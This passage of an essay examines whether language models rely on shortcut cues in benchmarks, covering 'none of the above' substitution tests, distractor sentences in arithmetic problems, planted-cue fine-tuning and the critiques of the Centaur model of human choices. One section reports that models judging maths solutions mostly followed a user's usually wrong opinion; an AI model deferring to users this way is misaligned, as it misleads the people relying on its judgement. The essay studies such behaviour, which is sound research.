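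The new pairs may also contain stronger cues than MNLI. The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs right, 11 points more than on MNLI. Similarly, in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

Accuracy on complete pairs is the most useful column for the reliance claim. The models scored 1 to 5 points higher on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs, with an average gap of 3 points. If the two styles are otherwise equally hard, the cues add about that much. The estimate is rough because the samples are small, the pairs are easy and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Most pairs also had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis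 used a single prompt for each task and acknowledge that other wordings could change the absolute scores.

### When knowledge replaces the evidence

A model can also remain accurate after parts of its input are deleted even if it neither uses cues nor has memorized the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. A classifier given only the questions answered 64.5% of the newer ones correctly, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. The questions therefore seem to contain few simple cues.

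Even so, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% without the premise. These figures use AUC instead of accuracy because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was incomplete. They lost little performance when given only the nouns and verbs of the evidence, so the reversal found on MNLI did not occur. The researchers also found no sign of memorisation, and think it most likely that the models already knew the biomedical facts. High accuracy on damaged input therefore isn't enough to show that a model uses a shortcut.

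### What carries over to injected options

Deleting words can't reveal a magnet option, because deletion adds nothing that a model could prefer. Like injection, it also produces unfamiliar input. But a tester could apply the same split to RACE without altering any test question. The tester would train and test a model on the options alone, then compare an ordinary model's accuracy on the questions that the options-only model gets right with its accuracy on the rest. The ordinary model's error rate on the second group would put an upper limit on the share of answers in the first group that cues in the options could have changed from wrong to right.

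A similar split would make the injection test more informative. As the invented model A showed, a model that favours "not" everywhere can still choose the right option over a magnet containing "not" when the right option contains the word too. The tester could therefore compare how much the magnet hurts performance on questions with and without "not" in the right option. The two groups would have to be equally easy for the model before the injection, since a right option with a large lead is harder to displace.

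## Can the test be used when the training data are unknown?

A tester can check whether RACE could have taught a model to prefer options with "not" by counting how often such options are right in RACE's training questions. But developers of general language models rarely publish the huge collections of text they use for training, so an outsider can't count how often a cue was right, retrain the model without it, or say which inputs the model has never seen.

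The preference claim can still be tested, because the test requires only the model's answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to an injection test on eleven recent models. The researchers took sets of five questions about one long passage, put all the options into a single list, and had the model match each question to its answer. When they replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages, every model scored at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Typical irrelevant options therefore seldom seem to mislead these models, though a search through thousands might still find some that often do.

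The source claim is the hardest to support when the training data are unknown, because the evidence for it comes from counting or changing those data. For the reliance claim, a tester can still count cues in the benchmark and compare accuracy when a cue points to the right answer with accuracy when it points to a wrong one. But the model may also answer correctly because it saw the question during pre-training. The inability claim is harder to test too, because if accuracy falls sharply when the tester removes a cue, the tester can't check whether the altered questions were unfamiliar to the model.

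### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Some researchers have looked for a test that works without the training data. They replace the right option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes the right answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. After a clinician checked the changed questions, 68 remained.

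All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% (six questions), o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which loss.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a fall in performance suggests that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) recommends the test for the same purpose.

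Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, ran a larger version on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from unpublished Spanish university-entrance exams. These are some of their results for the English versions:

| Model | MMLU | Unpublished exams |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 92% → 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 85% → 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 87% → 53% |
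| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 60% → 54% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% → 9% | 72% → 14% |

They report average losses of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exams. These are relative losses, so a model whose score falls from 80% to 40% has lost 50%. Across the 16 models in their table, the average losses were about 36 percentage points on MMLU and 32 on the exams. They conclude that the models with the largest losses probably answer from memory rather than by reasoning.

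If memory of the benchmark caused the losses, they should nearly disappear on exams the models can't have seen, but they were almost as large there. Even the small difference may have another cause, since some questions on the unpublished exams have three options instead of the four in MMLU and so may leave fewer wrong options to reject.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also say that models lose more in a dataset's original language, which they read as a sign of memorisation. But their average losses were slightly larger in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the unpublished exams it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

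The models may well remember facts rather than exam questions, as a defender could reply, but remembering facts is a large part of what these exams are meant to test.

### What else could cause the fall?

Some changed questions no longer have a clear answer. In an example from Tam and colleagues, the right answer is "a fetus", and removing it makes "an embryo" a tempting second best. They had GPT-4o judge which MMLU questions suit the change, and the average share that did ranged from about 50% in the social sciences to 73% in science and mathematics. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, because they removed only questions whose options would clash with the new one, such as "all of the above". Many of the errors they counted may therefore be defensible answers. Unclear questions can't explain much of the fall on MedQA, because a clinician had checked the questions there.

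The change also makes the task harder. To answer the original question, a model only has to rank the right option above the others, but to answer the changed one, it has to decide that even the best remaining option isn't good enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models normally only rank the options. Such a model could know a lot of medicine and still fail the changed questions.

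People find the changed questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The drop was smaller in *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021), where students got 87% right without such an option, and 81% or 85% on two types of question with it.

The subject also matters. In Tam and colleagues' tests, models lost about a fifth of their accuracy in college and high-school mathematics but two thirds in business ethics. This may be because in mathematics a model can calculate the answer and notice that it's missing, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another.

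A third possible cause is a low option prior. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that exams often include "none of the others" but it is rarely the right answer, so models may have learned to avoid it. Suppose a model expects the phrase to be right 10% of the time and each of the other three options 30% of the time. It will choose the phrase only if its knowledge favors the phrase over each of the others by a factor of more than three. This could explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo got 9% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

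A model that avoids the phrase for this reason may have learned a real cue, but the tester added that cue. The original questions don't contain the phrase, so avoiding it can't have produced the model's right answers to them.

### Putting the same option where it is wrong

A tester can narrow down the causes by also inserting the phrase in place of a wrong option, and by using questions the model can't have seen. The table shows what each cause predicts for accuracy:

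| Cause of the fall | Phrase replaces a wrong option | Phrase replaces the right option in unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the exam questions | Little change | Little or no fall |
| Avoiding the phrase | Little change or a small gain | Fall |
| Trouble rejecting every option | Little change | Fall |
| Confusion caused by an unusual option | Fall | Fall |

Unlike Bedi and colleagues and Sánchez Salido and colleagues, Tam and colleagues also tested the phrase as a wrong option. Their 28 models averaged 73.8% on unmodified questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. General confusion is therefore a poor explanation for most of the 39-point fall. Memory of the questions is also unlikely to be the main cause, given the results on unpublished exams. The remaining explanations are that models avoid the phrase and that they have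 trouble rejecting every other option.

To tell these apart, it helps to know how often a model chooses the phrase in each condition. Eltahir and colleagues report this for newer models, tested without extended reasoning on questions about long passages:

| Model | Chooses "none of these" when it is right | Chooses it when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 18% | 72 points |
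| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 13% | 43 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 9% | 36 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 27% | 35 points |

The differences suggest that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B are about equally good at noticing when the right answer is missing, and that Gemma is more reluctant to choose the phrase. Gemma looks much worse if you read only the first column. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much better at noticing than either, so the large losses of 2025 don't describe all current models.

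The wording of the phrase also affects how often a model chooses it. In Tam and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose "None of the above" 32% of the time when that was the correct answer, but chose "Answer not found" only 13% of the time when that was correct. Rejecting the other options should be equally hard with either phrase, so the gap probably comes from the wording.

How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that models chose it in 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong options. On one legal dataset, they chose it in only 7% to 37% of lists that used the question's own wrong options. A fixed reluctance to choose "none of the above" can't explain this difference.

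Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions of all three types. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where the phrase was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. The model had therefore become more likely to choose the phrase, but the gain was three times the loss, so it had probably also become better at distinguishing when the phrase was right. Its score on unmodified questions hardly changed. Much of the original failure therefore came from difficulty with the new option, which a little training could reduce.

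### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Testers can also add irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. For example, if Anna picks 40 apples and five are smaller than the rest, she still has 40 apples, but a model that uses every number may subtract five and answer 35. Using every number would be a good rule for school problems if they rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

Models did poorly in early studies. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues in which a single irrelevant sentence could substantially reduce accuracy on school problems. GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark, added sentences that were on topic but unnecessary, and models again had difficulty ignoring them.

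Some later models remained vulnerable. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school problems in Bangla with two added distractors. That test had only 60 problems, and both models are well behind the best reasoning models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about those. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that errors increased with the number of distractors, and faster in problems that needed more steps. Training on problems with distractors helped, but as with the RACE models, it would help whether the errors came from a learned cue or from unfamiliar input.

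*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares irrelevant clauses that seem to belong to the calculation with a control, filler of the same length containing the same number. When models wrote out their steps, the filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, about half as much as the seemingly relevant clauses. Filler without digits had no detectable effect. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from the extra number rather than the extra text alone, and is larger when the number seems relevant.

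This supports the claim that the models prefer to use every number, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from. The models may have learned it from school problems. They may also have learned from ordinary writing that people usually mention things for a reason, which is a sensible assumption outside a trick question. The preference also can't produce right answers alone, because a model that uses every number still has to choose the right operations.

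### Why the model's answers don't reveal its training data

Once a tester has found a cue, a natural next question is what the model would answer without it. One approach is to edit the input so that the cue takes each of its possible values, and then average the model's answers. Matton and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, under a common model of how shortcuts arise, the best prediction that ignores the cue is a weighted average of this kind:

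$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, m(x_s), \qquad w_s(x) = P_{\text{train}}(s \mid \text{relevant content of } x)$$

Here $x_s$ is the text with the cue set to *s*, and $m(x_s)$ is the probability the model assigns to one of two possible labels. Among training texts with the same relevant content, the weight $w_s$ is the share in which the cue had the value *s*. This share depends on the training data, and in general it cannot be calculated from the model and unlabelled test data.

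One of their tasks is to decide from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, where gender is the cue. Suppose the model gives "attorney" a probability of 80% when the biography is about a man and 50% when the same biography is about a woman. Two very different training sets (both invented) could have produced these answers:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men among attorneys | 80% | 50% |
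| Men among paralegals | 50% | 20% |
| Weight of the male version | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Probability of "attorney" without the cue | 71% | 62% |

In the first set, being a man multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The model's odds for the male version are 4 to 1, so the odds without the cue are 4/1.6, or 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. In the second set, the factor is 2.5, so the odds without the cue are 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The model gives the same answers in both cases, so we can't tell from them which figure is right. We can still measure the strength of the preference, because changing the gender changes the odds by a factor of four in both sets.

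The tester can recover the weights under two further assumptions. The probability the model gives to a whole text must match how common that text was in training. The edited versions must differ in probability only because of the cue, not because one is longer or clumsier. The tester can then weight each version by the probability the model gives to its text.

The proof also assumes, among other things, that the tester knows the cue and can edit it without changing anything else relevant, and that the model's answers match the label frequencies in its training data. Matton and colleagues offer checks that need no labels, such as testing whether one version gets nearly all the weight. These checks can reveal some violations, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

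Equal weights are enough if a tester only needs to rank texts from least to most likely to have a given label, though the probabilities may be wrong. Under the same model of shortcuts, the cue shifts the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so averaging over the same versions of each text preserves the order.

Matton and colleagues tried this on six language models that they had not fine-tuned. The models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct after reading a user's opinion of it, which was usually wrong. Their average AUC was 0.113, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they mostly followed the user. With equal weights, the average AUC rose to 0.609. The experiment shows a strong preference for agreeing with the user, but not which training data taught the models to agree.

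### Working around the missing data

A few developers publish their training text, and a tester can search it for a suspected cue, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for copies of test items. Counting how often the cue matched the correct answer is harder, because much of the text has no labeled answers. The result also may not apply to models trained on other text.

New questions avoid memorised answers, and writing them in pairs with different right answers can reveal whether a model just favours one answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a question that circulated online in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may just favour driving. To check, one can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, which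 changes the right answer to "walk", as in a contrast set.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind and fixed the wording before testing any model on them. The table shows how often some models chose the action that a hidden requirement would call for:

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
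| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if you read only the first column, but it often chose the same action when there was no reason to. The human figures make people look somewhat better than they are, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the pairs. Later models may also train on new questions, which would then no longer be new to them.

Finally, a tester can fine-tune a general model on data with a planted cue. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with Llama 3 8B and COCONUT, a method in which a model does its intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. They arranged the MMLU training questions so that about 75% of the right answers were at C. On a test whose right answers were spread evenly across the options, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training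 on the original questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the model may have chosen C mainly when it would have been wrong anyway.

A second cue had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues placed a passage that was related to the right answer but didn't state it before questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The model trained with these passages answered nearly 100% of questions correctly when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost none when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages stayed slightly above 60% in all three tests, so unfamiliar input can't explain the difference.

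For this cue and this fine-tuned model, the experiment supports the preference, source and reliance claims, and the 13% result nearly supports the inability claim. Like other experiments with planted cues, it doesn't show which cues the model had already learned.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that COCONUT encourages shortcuts. Their evidence is weaker here, because they didn't train a comparison model on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout. Errors that matched the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, when COCONUT began to replace the written steps. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice, which may have contributed to the rise.

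## Does relying on a cue show that the model does not understand the task?

The model that Zhang and colleagues trained with helpful passages could hardly answer any questions without them. Critics sometimes conclude that a model doesn't understand a task on the much weaker evidence that it uses a cue. A dispute about Centaur, a model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments, shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. One of Centaur's critics, Nai Ding, also worked on the RACE attack.

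### A model of people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of the general language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on records of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices. Each training text is a transcript of one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions, then lists what the participant saw, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what happened as a result.

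In one memory experiment, participants see a series of letters and must press E if a letter matches the one two places earlier, and K otherwise. Fine-tuning adjusted Centaur to predict only the keys, not the rest of the text. Centaur's correct prediction is whatever key the participant pressed, even if that was a mistake.

Binz and colleagues measured the quality of the predictions by the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the choices people made:

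$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(c_t \mid \text{transcript before } c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the participant's actual choice and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that choice. A lower NLL is better. A model that gives two keys 50% each has an NLL of 0.69.

Centaur averaged an NLL of 0.44 on participants who were not in its training data, and Llama without the fine-tuning averaged 0.58. Binz and colleagues also tested cognitive models, which averaged 0.56. These are sets of equations that psychologists design to describe behaviour in one type of experiment. An NLL of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the key the person pressed, and 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur also predicted better than Llama in several experiments that were not in its training data, such as a set of logic problems.

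### The case against Centaur

Xie and Zhu (2025) made the first critique in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat cognitive models even when the text described no task, but it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the past choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the transcripts of four tasks in three ways and measured the NLL of the human choices each time:

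| Condition | What Centaur received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-free | Everything except the instructions | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks and than Llama on two |
| Misleading instruction | The same, after an order always to output J | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks and than Llama on two |
| Context-free | Only the keys the participant had pressed | Better than the cognitive models on two tasks |

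In all four tasks, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the three changes. Liu and Ding accept that the model is sensitive to context, but suggest that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Liu and Ding gave Centaur a misleading instruction that began "You must always output the character J". They didn't count correct answers, but measured how much probability Centaur gave to the keys that people had pressed. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly reported that the instruction was "Please choose option A" and that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers.

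The best argument for Liu and Ding's conclusion starts from the scope that Binz and colleagues claim for Centaur, "any experiment expressible in natural language". An experiment in which participants must always press J falls within that scope, and nearly all of them would press J. Instructions also define the task for participants. As Liu and Ding point out in their preprint's abstract, people need the information that the three changes remove. If Centaur still predicts people's choices well without that information, it is probably not reproducing the process that leads them from instructions to choices.

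### What the transcript still reveals

Liu and Ding assume that a model which understands the task should do no better than chance without the instructions or the context. But the rest of the transcript often reveals the task. In the memory experiment, anyone who reads a few dozen letters and key presses can work out that E means a match. A reader needs the instructions mainly for the first few choices. If removing them raises the NLL from 0.40 to 0.69 on the first 3 of 100 choices and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by less than 0.01.

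Liu and Ding saw this problem and added the misleading instruction to keep Centaur from inferring the real one. The misleading instruction doesn't prevent this, because the transcript that follows still contains everything the participant saw and pressed. The transcript also shows the participant disobeying the misleading instruction. Suppose that people who follow that instruction press J 99% of the time, and people who ignore it press J half the time. A reader who is 99% sure at first that the participant will follow it should, after two presses of another key, put the odds at about 25 to 1 that the participant is ignoring it. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, so it would be a mistake to keep predicting J.

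Such a transcript is also unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, where the instructions closely followed those of the real experiments. Centaur could learn from that data that instructions help predict choices, but not what to do when the two conflict. In some tasks, J may not have been one of the keys, since the example transcripts of Binz and colleagues use pairs such as B and C or N and U.

A fairer test would look only at the first choice of a session, when no earlier choices can influence the prediction or contradict the instructions. In the memory experiment, the first letter can't match an earlier one, so the original instructions imply K. If the tester swaps the two keys in the instructions, the prediction should change to E. A model that still predicted K would be ignoring the instructions.

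Even the context-free condition, which leaves only the list of keys a participant pressed, contains information that helps predict the next key. If a participant pressed J 80% of the time, a reader who knows nothing about the experiment can give J a probability of 80% and reach an NLL of 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing. Better-than-chance predictions in this condition therefore don't show that Centaur failed to understand the task when it had the full text.

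### Beating a cognitive model is not beating chance

Liu and Ding mostly compare Centaur with the cognitive models, and those comparisons mean less than they seem to. The table shows the NLL that Binz and colleagues published for the four tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, list these figures next to the score for guessing:

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
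|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among many slot machines with related payouts | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Judging a quantity from several clues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Deciding which trees to plant in two gardens | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Learning several tasks from rewards | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

On the gardening task, the cognitive model does worse than guessing, which means giving each of the two keys 50%. This can happen when a model is overconfident. If it gives one key 80% and people press that key only half the time, its NLL is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

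Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur captures human behaviour best, which are also the ones on which it outperformed the cognitive models by the most. Its fit could therefore get much worse and still be better than theirs. On the slot-machine task, its NLL could rise by 0.9 before it matched the cognitive model's.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because they used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur can pick up a participant's habits from the transcript. Binz and colleagues fitted them this way because they wanted to predict new participants. A better baseline for the context-free condition would be a rule that predicts each key in proportion to how often the participant has pressed it so far. If Centaur did no better than this rule, it would be using only the participant's habits.

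### Are past choices a cue?

Whether relying on past choices is a shortcut depends on what Centaur is for. If the task is to predict what a particular person will do next, their past choices are legitimate evidence. If the task is to reproduce how people think about gambles or gardens, a rule such as "people often repeat their last choice" is a shortcut, because it can predict well while leaving out most of what the experiment is about.

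Binz and colleagues want Centaur to do both, so the critics have a point. But they also tested how well Centaur predicts without a person's past choices. For two experiments, one about gambles and the other about choosing between money now and money later, they estimated how well anyone could predict the answers without information about the individual. Centaur did much better than this limit because it could also use the participant's earlier answers. When it had to predict each answer separately, it fell to about half the limit, roughly level with the cognitive models.

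This supports Xie and Zhu's claim that much of Centaur's advantage comes from past choices, since its lead over the cognitive models in these two experiments disappeared without those choices. It also counts against the inability claim, because Centaur still predicted about as well as the cognitive models, which were designed to make such predictions. But those models scored about 0.66 in both experiments, only slightly better than the 0.69 for guessing.

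In another test, Centaur played through whole experiments with its own choices in the transcript instead of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It had no human choices to copy, so it must have used the payouts to find the better machine, or done something equally effective. Binz and colleagues tried this on only three types of experiment.

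### Removing more of the transcript

Oh and Gobet examined the critics' claims on more tasks. They trained smaller language models on Centaur's training data and tested those instead of Centaur. The eight models in their main comparison had an average negative log-likelihood between 0.509 and 0.537 on participants outside the training data, and Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it under the same conditions. The smaller models are therefore good stand-ins for Centaur on the experiments it was trained on.

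They removed parts of the transcripts of 27 experiments step by step and calculated how much of each model's improvement over guessing survived:

| What remains of the transcript | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with vague words in place of what the participant saw and the results | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

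In the last two conditions, the models also received a short list of the possible responses. The vague wording used phrases such as "a shape" instead of "a big black triangle", or "some points" instead of a number.

The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's results. The other figures show that these models don't predict from past choices alone. If they ignored what the participant saw, it would make no difference whether the text described a black triangle or just a shape. Oh and Gobet add that past choices predict well on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu studied, so how much a model depends on past choices varies by task.

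However, a model without useful information can reach 0% by giving every option the same probability, so the negative figures show that the altered text also led the models to make confident wrong predictions. None of the training transcripts had vague words in place of details. Oh and Gobet attribute most of the drop to lost information, but unfamiliar input must explain part of it. To find out how well a model can predict from past choices alone, they would have to train a new one on only those choices, as in a partial-input baseline.

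A second experiment is less open to this objection. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the earlier trials carries no information. Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction, and the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed. On this task, at least, the models didn't rely on the order of past choices.

Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply to the critiques, and they had not answered Live Science's questions when its article appeared. One of the first critics, Jian-Qiao Zhu, has since co-authored *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* with them (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Centaur predicts behaviour in new experiments better than the model it started from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Centaur has therefore learned something that carries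 over to new tasks. What it learned may still be partly a shortcut, because people probably repeat themselves in new experiments too.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the critique didn't refute the broader programme but did enough to shift the burden of proof. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in Liu and Ding's paper. The results with separate answers and with smaller models now make the strong claim that Centaur ignores the task hard to defend.

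Some critics use "understanding" to mean explaining how people think, rather than being able to do the task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that predicting behaviour successfully does not amount to explaining it. Oh and Gobet agree that models of this kind explain nothing about how people reach a choice. These criticisms could be true even if Centaur followed every instruction perfectly, so whether it can do the task is a separate question.

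### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who speaks perfect French may fail a French test in a noisy room. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers often forget this distinction when they test language models. They describe two errors. One is to overlook outside factors that keep a model from showing an ability it has. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different strategy from humans.

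Failure on the RACE attack is poor evidence that the models can't understand the passage, because they couldn't see which options "A, B and C" referred to. It would also be a mistake to dismiss everything Centaur gets from past choices simply because a participant does the task in another way. A psychologist trying to predict that participant would look at past choices too.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because someone defending a model can blame almost any failure on the test. The excuse is credible only if performance recovers when the tester removes the outside factor and leaves the task the same. There is some evidence of this for options like "all of the above", since Hanna and Feng's models did much better when they saw the whole list. The sentence about the movie doesn't refer to any other option, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

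### When it is reasonable to follow a cue

A model can use a cue and still be able to do the task without it. Some of the language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested relied on cues when most of the useful words were missing, but correctly labelled nearly all complete sentence pairs when the known cues were absent.

People do the same. A student who has no idea of the answer may choose "all of the above" because it is usually right, and nobody concludes that the student can't read. The student is using a base rate, which is how often something is true in general, before one looks at the particular case. Probability theory gives a rule for combining a base rate with evidence:

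$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds from the base rate} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

Suppose, as in the invented example at the beginning, that "all of the above" is right in 40 of the 50 questions where it appears. Its base rate is then 80%, and each of the other three options has about 6.7%. Before reading the passage, a student should consider "all of the above" 12 times as likely as option B. What the student should choose afterwards depends on how strongly the passage favours B:

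| Evidence for B over "all of the above" | Final odds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (factor of 1) | 12 to 1 against B | "All of the above" |
| Weak (factor of 4) | 3 to 1 against B | "All of the above" |
| Strong (factor of 100) | About 8 to 1 for B | B |

Following the base rate improves the student's chances in the first two rows but would be wrong in the third. Using the cue is therefore a mistake only if the student gives it more weight than the data justify or keeps following it when the passage clearly supports another answer.

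If a model weighs the cue sensibly, it should wrongly pick the answer the cue points to mainly on questions that the passage leaves unclear. To test this, the tester can sort the questions by how clearly the passage settles them, for instance by how often people agree on the answer, and compare how often the model makes this mistake in each group. If it makes the mistake just as often on the clear questions, it is either giving the cue too much weight or getting too little from the passage. The tester can distinguish these by checking the model's accuracy on equally clear questions without the cue.

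An injection test penalises models that use base rates sensibly. The tester makes sure that the injected option is always wrong, but the model can only estimate how often such an option is right from the data it has seen. Choosing "A, B and C" is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand the task. Base rates don't justify choosing the sentence about the movie, since a passage on another subject is strong evidence against that option.

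This defence doesn't apply if the cue never predicted the answer. If options containing "not" are right one time in four, the rate expected by chance, the base rate gives no reason to prefer them. So here too it matters how often the cue goes with the right answer in the training data. Liu and Ding, citing the RACE study, write that "all of the above" is often correct in reading tests and that this led models to favour it. But that study did not count how often such options were right, so it can't show whether the preference was reasonable.

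### An ability that irrelevant material defeats

Someone defending the critics can reply that this makes abilities too easy to have. Suppose a learner drives well but leaves the road whenever a passenger starts talking. An examiner wouldn't say the learner can drive but has trouble showing it. Similarly, when people say that someone understands a text, they expect that person to notice when a statement is unrelated to it. The people in the RACE control did so almost every time. On this view, checking for relevance is part of reading comprehension, and a model that fails to do it lacks the ability people had in mind.

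This is a good objection to anyone who treats every failure as only a performance problem. It is also why Liu and Ding are right to test Centaur with unusual instructions, since a model meant for every possible experiment should handle instructions it hasn't seen before.

But the standard has to allow for some failures. In Jia and Liang's tests, a single distracting sentence slightly lowered people's scores too, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't read. On RACE, the sentence about the movie lowered RoBERTa-large's score by only five percentage points, but it lowered ALBERT-base's by 35. It would be an exaggeration to say that RoBERTa-large can't do the task. The critics' description is much closer to the truth for ALBERT-base, because one irrelevant sentence removed most of its advantage over chance.

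Centaur's failure to obey the order to press J fits the objection less well. Liu and Ding wanted Centaur to follow the order, not to ignore it as irrelevant material, although the participant in the transcript plainly had not followed it. A human reader predicting that participant's next key would have ignored the order too.
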